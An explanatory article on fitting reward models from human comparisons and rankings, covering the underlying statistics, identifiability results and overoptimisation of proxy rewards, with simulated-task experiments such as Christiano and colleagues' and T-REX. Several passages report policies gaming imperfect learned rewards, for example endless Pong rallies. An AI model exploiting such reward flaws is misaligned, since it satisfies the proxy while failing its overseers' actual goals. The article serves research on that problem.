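# Learning Reward Models from Rankings and Pairwise Preferences, and What Happens When They Are Over-Optimised

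## How comparisons are turned into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to receive higher rewards in future. The system's behaviour follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action or response in each situation, and training changes this policy. In an Atari game, a programmer can take the reward straight from the score on the screen, but many other tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a good reward for these tasks in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it.

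A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a state, a stretch of behaviour or a written response. A program fits the function to human judgements, then trains the policy to score highly on it. The technique is best known from chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though much of the early work used games and simulated robots. Usually, a person compares two things and picks the better one. These comparisons provide only orderings, but reinforcement learning needs numbers, so a statistical assumption is needed to convert them.

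### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could score consistently. One person might give a clip of a robot 7 out of 10 where another would give it 5, and the same person's standards may shift over an afternoon of watching clips.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people make fewer errors when they compare items than when they give each one a number. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. Participants were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. For distances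 between cities, people who gave numbers ordered 46% of pairs wrongly, against 17% for people who compared. For areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. The rates were nearly equal for advertising taglines (31% and 29%), where no true answer existed and "error" meant disagreement between participants. Comparing was also faster in all seven experiments.

The error rates suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. If they did, their scores would contain everything a comparison does and more, since anyone can see which of two scores is larger. A single comparison still carries at most one bit of information, which is less than a good score. Shah and colleagues proved that, under standard noise models, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate with the number of answers, whether those answers are scores or comparisons. The choice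 therefore depends on whether comparisons are sufficiently less noisy in the task at hand.

In the more recent *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, 45,900 against 3,750, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the counts. Comparisons among landscapes do not show how a landscape ranks against a figure painting, or whether the best of a batch is any good, so the researchers also needed ratings. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place the rankings on a common scale of 1 to 5.

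The advantage may not carry over to machine judges. With a language model supplying the labels, *AIR* (2025) got better results when the model scored responses one at a time than when it compared pairs. Even so, Nathan Lambert reports in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

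Comparisons are far from perfectly repeatable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI responses three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small group, but this pattern fits the statistical models of comparison, which assume that people judge more consistently when the gap between two responses is wider.

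### From Thurstone to Plackett

Those models go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which started from the same inconsistency. A person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different days may change their preference. Thurstone supposed that each specimen's perceived excellence fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the person prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. He defined the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In his simplest version, Case V, the fluctuations have the same standard deviation for every specimen. The distance between two specimens on the scale can then be calculated from how often one is preferred to the other. If A is preferred 76% of the time, A and B are one standard deviation apart.

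Noise in a judge's choices is useful because we can use it to estimate how far A is above B. If the judge picks A three times in four, we can infer roughly how large the gap is, whereas if the judge always picked A, we would know only that A is above B.

Ernst Zermelo published a close relative of Thurstone's model in the late 1920s, for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic curve, which is easier to compute. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), who trace the model's history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two models usually fit data very similarly.

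In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which holds that the relative chance of choosing A over B does not depend on the other options. If an item's strength is defined as its probability of being chosen from the full set, the axiom implies that its probability of being chosen from any smaller set is its strength divided by the total strength of that set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Robin Plackett's 1975 work on permutations completed the extension to full rankings, known as the Plackett–Luce model, in which the best item is chosen first, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

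Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness in handling near-identical options. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Common sense suggests that the car should keep half the trips and the two buses should split the other half, but the axiom gives each of the three a third. The same problem arises when a ranked list of AI responses includes two near-copies. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe that statisticians often accept the axiom anyway because it makes the mathematics tractable. They also connect the two traditions by explaining that if Thurstone's fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) instead of a normal one, the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

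### The formulas, with an example

Write r(A) for the score of A, and A ≻ B for "A is preferred to B". The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. When the items are trajectory segments, meaning short stretches of consecutive observations and actions, r(A) is usually the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. For a full ranking of K items, numbered from best to worst, the Plackett–Luce model gives

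P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = the product, for j = 1 to K − 1, of exp r(j) / (exp r(j) + exp r(j+1) + … + exp r(K)).

If responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, and beats C with probability σ(2 − 0), or 88%. The probability of the full ranking A, B, C is the probability of choosing A from all three, multiplied by the probability of then choosing B over C. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%, and the second is 73%. Even with clearly separated scores, then, the ranking that matches them has a probability of only about 49%. The reverse ranking, C, B, A, has a probability of about 2%.

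Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential grows by the same factor, exp(100), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. A reward model's score of 102 therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers choose a zero point for convenience. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, shifts each model's scores so that the untrained policy averages 0. With language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, so one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises A's chance against B from 73% to 88%, because the size of a gap represents how reliably people choose the higher item.

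Fitting runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Suppose a person has preferred A to B. The loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the choice actually made. This is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising its sum over all comparisons is the same as finding the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. Call the model's probability for the recorded choice p. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to r(A) and +(1 − p) with respect to r(B). For a neural network the chain rule then gives the gradient

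−(1 − p) × (∇r(A) − ∇r(B)),

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is proportional to the probability the model had put on the wrong answer. With the scores above, a win for A over B exerts a push of 0.27. An upset in which C beats A exerts 0.88. Christiano and colleagues treat a tie as half a win for each side, which draws the two scores together.

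The push to widen the gap between two scores never quite reaches zero, so when one item wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss and no finite score is best. Hamilton and colleagues show that this cannot happen if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Christiano and colleagues dealt with extreme gaps partly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

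Bradley and Terry's method estimates one number per item from that item's wins and losses. A reward model instead computes the score from the item itself, using one network for all items, so it can score a response that nobody has compared with another. Gao and colleagues, for instance, built theirs from language models with an added output that produces a single number. The ability to score new items makes the method useful for training, but it also means that most of the scores a policy receives during training are extrapolations.

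No network that gives each item a single score can represent every pattern of choice. Fang and colleagues point out that if people reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores reproduces their preferences. Occasional cycles are harmless. If someone judged the three pairs in the example independently, the model would predict a cycle about 13% of the time, split equally between the two directions. The model fails when a steady majority supports every preference in the same cycle. Lambert objects more broadly that preferences are relational and unstable, and that treating them as a scalar reward made optimisation tractable but introduced biases that he regards as largely unsolvable.

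### Sources of ordered data and the training loop

Human choices are the most familiar source of comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could pick one, call them equal or decline to compare them. For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt.

Ranked demonstrations, which are several attempts at a task ordered from worst to best, are another source of comparisons. Ten attempts yield 45 pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss, or a single ranking for the Plackett–Luce model. The labels take little effort to collect, but an attempt that is better overall may still contain stretches that are worse than parts of a lower-ranked one.

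In a video of someone completing a task, a later frame usually shows a state closer to completion than an earlier one, so the later frame can be treated as preferred without anyone judging the pair. A function learned from these comparisons gives a progress reward, which estimates how far along the task a state is. The assumption does not hold where the person pauses, makes a mistake or has to undo a step deliberately.

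With human choices, Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes it so as to raise the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. A program selects pairs of trajectory segments from the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

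Researchers have to keep collecting comparisons during training because the policy keeps changing. Comparisons from the first hour cover the behaviour of an untrained system and provide little information about what a skilled one does later. The process takes little of people's time, since in these experiments with games and simulated robots they gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Other researchers fit the reward model once and then leave it fixed, which makes the effect of optimisation easier to study.

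### Optimising against the fitted reward

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training. Best-of-n means drawing n responses from the policy and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The starting policy is the reference policy, and a larger n moves the output further away from it. Researchers usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, the average, over outputs of the new policy, of

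log (probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a policy identical to the reference and log 2, about 0.69 nats, for one that drops responses making up half of the reference's probability and doubles the probability of the others.

The conventional value of the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be a response's rank, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n × u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n responses, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The divergence grows very slowly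 with n, from 0.19 nats for n = 2 to about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

The calculation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better output almost every time, and the true divergence cannot exceed log 2. At n = 10 it is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The formula is close for long responses, because each exact text is very improbable, as long as n is not too large.

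Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and it commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the reference. KL-regularised optimisation looks for the policy π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β × (KL divergence of π from the reference policy),

where β sets the price of moving. For a given prompt, the best possible policy has a closed form: it gives each response y a probability proportional to

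(reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, call this reweighted policy π* and the total of the weights Z. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0 as before. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, which are their Plackett–Luce probabilities of ranking first. Halving β to 0.5 raises A to 87%, and as β approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%. Adding a constant to all the scores again leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, it stays at zero however high its score, so this kind of optimisation can only amplify responses that the reference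 policy already produces, even if rarely.

The optimum amplifies mistakes in the reward by the same rule. If the reward model overrates a response by 3 points, the optimum multiplies that response's odds relative to a correctly scored one by about 20 at β = 1, and by about 400 at β = 0.5. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the imperfect learned reward the policy trains against, from the gold reward, which an experiment treats as the truth. The gold reward can be a simulator's own measure or a larger reward model. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its choices.

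Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but the gold reward stalls or falls. A gap between the two rewards is not enough, because a policy whose proxy score rises by 3 while its gold score rises by 1 is still improving.

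## Mathematical results on what comparisons can reveal about a reward

A fitted reward may be wrong because people have made too few comparisons, in which case collecting more will help. Other errors would remain no matter how many comparisons people made, because two different rewards can lead to the same choices. Mathematicians separate the two kinds of error by assuming unlimited data and working out which rewards would still fit it.

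### Noisy and noiseless choices

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several versions of it would fit the data, even if the data were unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless if all the versions lead to the same best policy, so they ask both what ambiguity a data source leaves and whether it matters for the intended use.

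Suppose first that people choose between trajectory segments with exactly the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. With unlimited repetitions, the frequency of each choice converges to its true probability, and inverting the logistic function gives the exact difference in partial return. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people can compare any two segments, these differences determine the reward of every possible step from one state to another. They also determine the zero point, because the theorem allows comparisons with an empty segment, whose return is 0, though it would be hard to ask a person to make such a comparison.

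Comparisons of whole trajectories alone do not fully determine the reward. Suppose we give each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. This change, called potential shaping, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Whole-trajectory comparisons also do not constrain the rewards of unreachable steps. Those rewards matter if the policy later moves to an environment where it can reach those steps.

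If people always choose the segment with the higher return, their choices determine less about the reward than noisy choices would. For example, a one-step task might offer a safe action that leads to a middling outcome and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. If the best, middling and worst outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0, the gamble is better because it is worth 1.5 on average. If they are worth 3, 2 and 0, the safe action is better. A person who never errs ranks the outcomes identically in both cases. With Bradley–Terry noise, the middling outcome would beat the worst one 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the frequencies would show which action to take.

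Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. If someone errs for other reasons, such as tiredness, the formula will convert their choice frequencies into the wrong reward gaps. Asking people to choose between lotteries over trajectories avoids the problem, because noiseless preferences between lotteries determine the reward up to potential shaping, a positive scale factor and the rewards of unreachable steps.

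### Labels that always agree

Noiseless labels also cause a problem in fitting. If A beats B in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap d between their scores grows, so no finite gap is best. The loss per comparison is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10.

In practice, the gap depends on when training stops. If the gap d starts at 0 and grows at the rate given by the gradient, 1/(1 + exp(d)), then after time t it satisfies d + exp(d) = t + 1. The gap is 4.6 at t = 100, 9.2 at t = 10,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Each hundredfold increase in training time on the same data adds about 4.6 to the gap.

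When A beats B in every comparison, a penalty on large scores keeps the gap between their scores finite. The gap then depends on the strength of the penalty, so it does not measure how much better A is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the average loss. For two items, the best gap is 2.1 when λ = 0.1, 3.9 when λ = 0.01 and 5.8 when λ = 0.001. The model then predicts that A will win 89%, 98% or 99.7% of the time, respectively.

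Datasets for language models come close to this case. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response typically appears in only one comparison. Every winner has therefore won all its comparisons, whether or not a second judge would have agreed. Because one network scores all the responses, it cannot always separate each pair independently, but a large enough network may come close.

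Even with noisy labels, large reward gaps are hard to measure. Estimating a preference probability as 51% when it is really 50% changes the estimated gap by 0.04, while estimating it as 98% when it is really 99% changes the gap by 0.70. Sun and colleagues' error bound also grows as probabilities approach 0 or 1, and they conclude that people should compare responses fairly close in reward.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a training objective with a KL term that opposes increases in the predicted probability more strongly as it approaches 1. The paper proves that this objective has a finite optimum and describes this as preventing "over-optimization", by which it means fitted probabilities approaching 1. A finite reward gap can still be the wrong size, and a policy trained on that reward can still overoptimise in the sense used here.

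The size of the reward gap matters in KL-regularised optimisation. At β = 1, a gap of 9.2 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 10,000, which can make A more likely than B even if B was more likely under the reference policy.

### A fitted reward can converge while the policy fails

When labels are noisy and the reward has a simple form, a finite number of comparisons comes with guarantees. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of an action. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, the Bradley–Terry method described earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps, taken over the pairs in the dataset, is at most a constant times

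(1/c) × √((k + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons and c shrinks exponentially as the possible range of rewards widens. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The same approach works for rankings, where they show that splitting each ranking into pairs also converges but is less efficient, with enough data, than using the Plackett–Luce likelihood.

The guarantee covers only an average over the pairs that people compared, and a policy may choose an action whose score depends on a feature that barely varies in those comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove this using an example with four actions and two features that matter. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

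| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

People compare actions 1 and 2 many times, which measures the second weight well. They compare actions 2 and 3 only once, and that choice is the only evidence about the first weight. Action 2 is worse than action 3, but it still wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, the fitted first weight becomes positive, action 1 appears better than action 4, and the policy loses at least one unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times people compare actions 1 and 2 (their proof uses n > 500). The average error over all n pairs still shrinks to zero, because only one pair is badly wrong.

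The remedy is a pessimistic estimate. The algorithm keeps every set of weights within the error bound, not just the best-fitting one, scores each policy by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. As long as the true weights are among those kept, no action's pessimistic score exceeds its true reward, so actions 1 and 2 score at most −0.9 and −1, respectively. Action 3 scores 0, and action 4's score rises towards 0.1 as n grows. The algorithm eventually picks action 4, even though it was never compared with another action, because the comparisons of actions 1 and 2 provide an estimate of the weight on its only feature.

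Pessimism works here because the data cover the features of the best policy. Otherwise, the algorithm might reject the best action along with the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a reason to use penalties that keep a language model near its original policy. The two kinds of penalty are only loosely similar, though, because theirs depends on which features people have compared, while a KL penalty depends on how probable a response was under the original policy.

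The assumption that the features are known is also strong. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that does not vanish with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Sun and colleagues proved convergence for neural networks that score fixed numerical representations of responses, provided the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close enough to the best fit. The guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the number of dimensions in the representation grows, and language models commonly use representations with thousands of dimensions.

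### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether fitting Bradley–Terry probabilities is necessary. Choosing the best of several responses requires only their order, which any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward preserves. Their condition, order consistency, requires the fitted reward to rank every pair of responses as the true reward does, but not to match the size of the difference.

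Real labels contain mistakes, so Sun and colleagues assume only that people are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in true reward between two responses is larger. Both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this assumption. They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the noisy labels will, with high probability, also order most pairs correctly. This allows a simpler training method, in which an ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score. Sun and colleagues compared this method with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs and report that the classifier works well as a reward model.

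The argument holds for best-of-n, which depends only on which response scores highest. It does not extend to KL-regularised optimisation. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, changing three responses' scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 20, 1 and 0 preserves their order but raises the top response's probability from 66.5% to nearly 100%. Order alone also does not determine whether to choose a gamble or a safe action.

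Order consistency also gives no reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would remove the freedom to add a different constant for each prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of score distributions, these comparisons also produce fewer wrong labels on average, because the score gaps tend to be wider. In a normally distributed example, doubling the standard deviation of the scores raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. This result is in tension with their advice to compare close responses, which helps to measure the size of a gap but makes the order harder to get right.

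### A likelihood that favours the wrong action

A reward learned from correctly ranked demonstrations can still be highest for the wrong action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. The example has three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A good demonstrator always takes action 1 and a bad one always takes action 3. Two identical middling demonstrators nearly always take action 2 and occasionally take action 1.

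The data contain three comparisons, all correct, in which the good demonstrator and the two middling ones each beat the bad one. The fitted rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1. Giving reward to action 3 only lowers the likelihood, so all the reward must be divided between actions 1 and 2. Reward on action 2 helps explain two comparisons, while reward on action 1 mainly helps explain one.

If the middling demonstrators take action 1 in 1% of cases, the true reward gives the three recorded choices a combined probability of 18%. Giving all the reward to action 2 raises that probability to 27%, the highest value possible. Every reward that maximises the likelihood therefore leads to a policy that always takes action 2 and earns none of the true reward.

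The construction depends on the fixed total. If each action could instead have any reward between 0 and 1, the likelihood would be highest with actions 1 and 2 both at 1, so they would tie rather than be reversed. The construction also never compares the good demonstrator with a middling one. If the good demonstrator beat a middling one just once, the best fit under the original constraint would give action 1 a reward of nearly 0.9. The example shows that maximising a ranking likelihood is not guaranteed to work in general, but not how often it fails on ordinary data.

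Kim and colleagues' own method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a limit stated for that demonstrator. It succeeds here partly because the good demonstrator's stated limit of zero gives it more information.

### Pooling people who disagree

The results so far assume that there is one true reward to recover. Siththaranjan and colleagues study choices that also depend on hidden context, their term for anything that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model as input, such as who is choosing or what instructions that person had. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking.

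Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone is consistent, and the reward model's training data does not include who made which choice.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. If C were removed, A would come first. The majority could also put A first by falsely ranking C above B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

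Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and gain 1 from other content and nothing from the grant information, while the other 20% gain 10 from the grant information and nothing from other content. The grant information is then worth 2 per user on average, and the other content 0.8. If the poorer students gained only 2 from the grant information, its average would be 0.4. In both cases, 80% of comparisons favour the other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. The fitted order does match it when the hidden variation is independent for each option and has the same,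 reasonably well-behaved distribution.

They showed a practical effect using an early chatbot dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for one trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

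Pooled pairwise comparisons may not show that people disagree. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because only two of the six possible orders would appear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

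### Preferences that run in a circle

Consistent individuals can also form a group whose preferences are intransitive. If a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. All three Borda counts are 50%, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair, when each pair actually splits two to one.

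When the majorities differ in size, the scores pick a winner, but a majority prefers another option to it. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The average win rates are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B, so A gets the highest score even though most people prefer C to A. No set of scores can avoid this problem when majority preferences form a cycle.

An alternative to a single score is to treat the choice of response as a game between two players, each trying to produce the response people prefer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes this approach, called Nash learning from human feedback, to Munos and colleagues. The solution is a mixture of responses that no other response beats more than half the time. In the example with unequal majorities, the mixture is two-thirds C, one-sixth A and one-sixth B, so the response with the highest fitted score appears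 only one-sixth of the time.

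## Simulated tasks with a known reward: comparing clips and ranking demonstrations

Theorems cannot settle how well a neural network learns a reward from a few hundred comparisons. Simulators allow a clean test because they contain a known reward, such as a game's score or the distance a robot has walked. Researchers hide this true reward from the learner, train a policy on a reward learned from comparisons, and use the true reward to score the result. They can also train a second policy directly on the true reward to see how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons.

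Many experiments also use the hidden reward to produce labels. A program compares the true returns of two clips and always marks the clip with the higher return as preferred. These synthetic labels are easy to produce and contain no mistakes, so they test the fitting method but not whether people can supply the comparisons.

The reward can leak to the learner in other ways. A network could read an Atari score off the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. Restarting the simulator whenever a robot falls also reveals that falling is bad, so they replaced those restarts with a penalty that the system had to learn from comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

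### Learning from short clips

Besides the seven games, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors supplied most of the human labels and spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. They were told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how many lives the player had left or which level it had reached. This instruction suits a reward model based on partial returns.

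The reward model consisted of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy trained on the average of their outputs. Networks fitted to slightly different data tend to make similar predictions for familiar behaviour and different ones for unfamiliar behaviour. The program therefore drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

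On the robot tasks, 700 labels produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function rewarded any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy got useful feedback sooner. Human labels usually ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. They worked better than synthetic labels for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

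Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, policies matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, but never caught up with it in Breakout or Space Invaders. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, results in most games were similar to those from synthetic labels or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. The policy has to overtake other cars, and random driving rarely does this, but the human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

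Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on tasks with no built-in score. They taught a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. The evidence for the results is a set of videos, because there was no true reward to measure against.

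### Removing one component at a time

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method in turn, using synthetic labels. When they compared single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, performance changed a great deal, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A longer clip gives more information per comparison but less per frame. With human labellers, very short clips also waste time, since people need a moment to work out what they are seeing. For longer clips, comparison time grew in proportion to clip length, so they chose the shortest clips for which this held.

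Choosing questions by disagreement was less clearly useful. In some tasks it did worse than choosing at random, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation to asking the most informative question. They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

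The most damaging change was collecting labels only at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. This is probably because clips of an untrained player show many points lost and few won.

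### T-REX: a dozen ranked attempts

Collecting labels throughout training ties up a person for as long as the policy is learning. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, moved all the human work to the beginning. Their algorithm, T-REX, is intended to learn from poor demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to do, and then to do it better. On Atari it works as follows:

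1. Someone ranks 12 demonstrations from worst to best, which takes at most 66 pairwise comparisons.
2. A program picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a sub-clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the one from the better demonstration as preferred. It repeats this to make 6,000 pairs.
3. A network learns to give the preferred sub-clips higher total rewards, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
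4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on this reward for 50 million frames, without further labels.

The second step turns a few rankings into plenty of training data, but some of the labels are wrong. Brown and colleagues reduced these errors by requiring the sub-clip from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one, and also pushes the reward to rise as a game goes on. The assumption is similar to the one behind progress rewards, but weaker.

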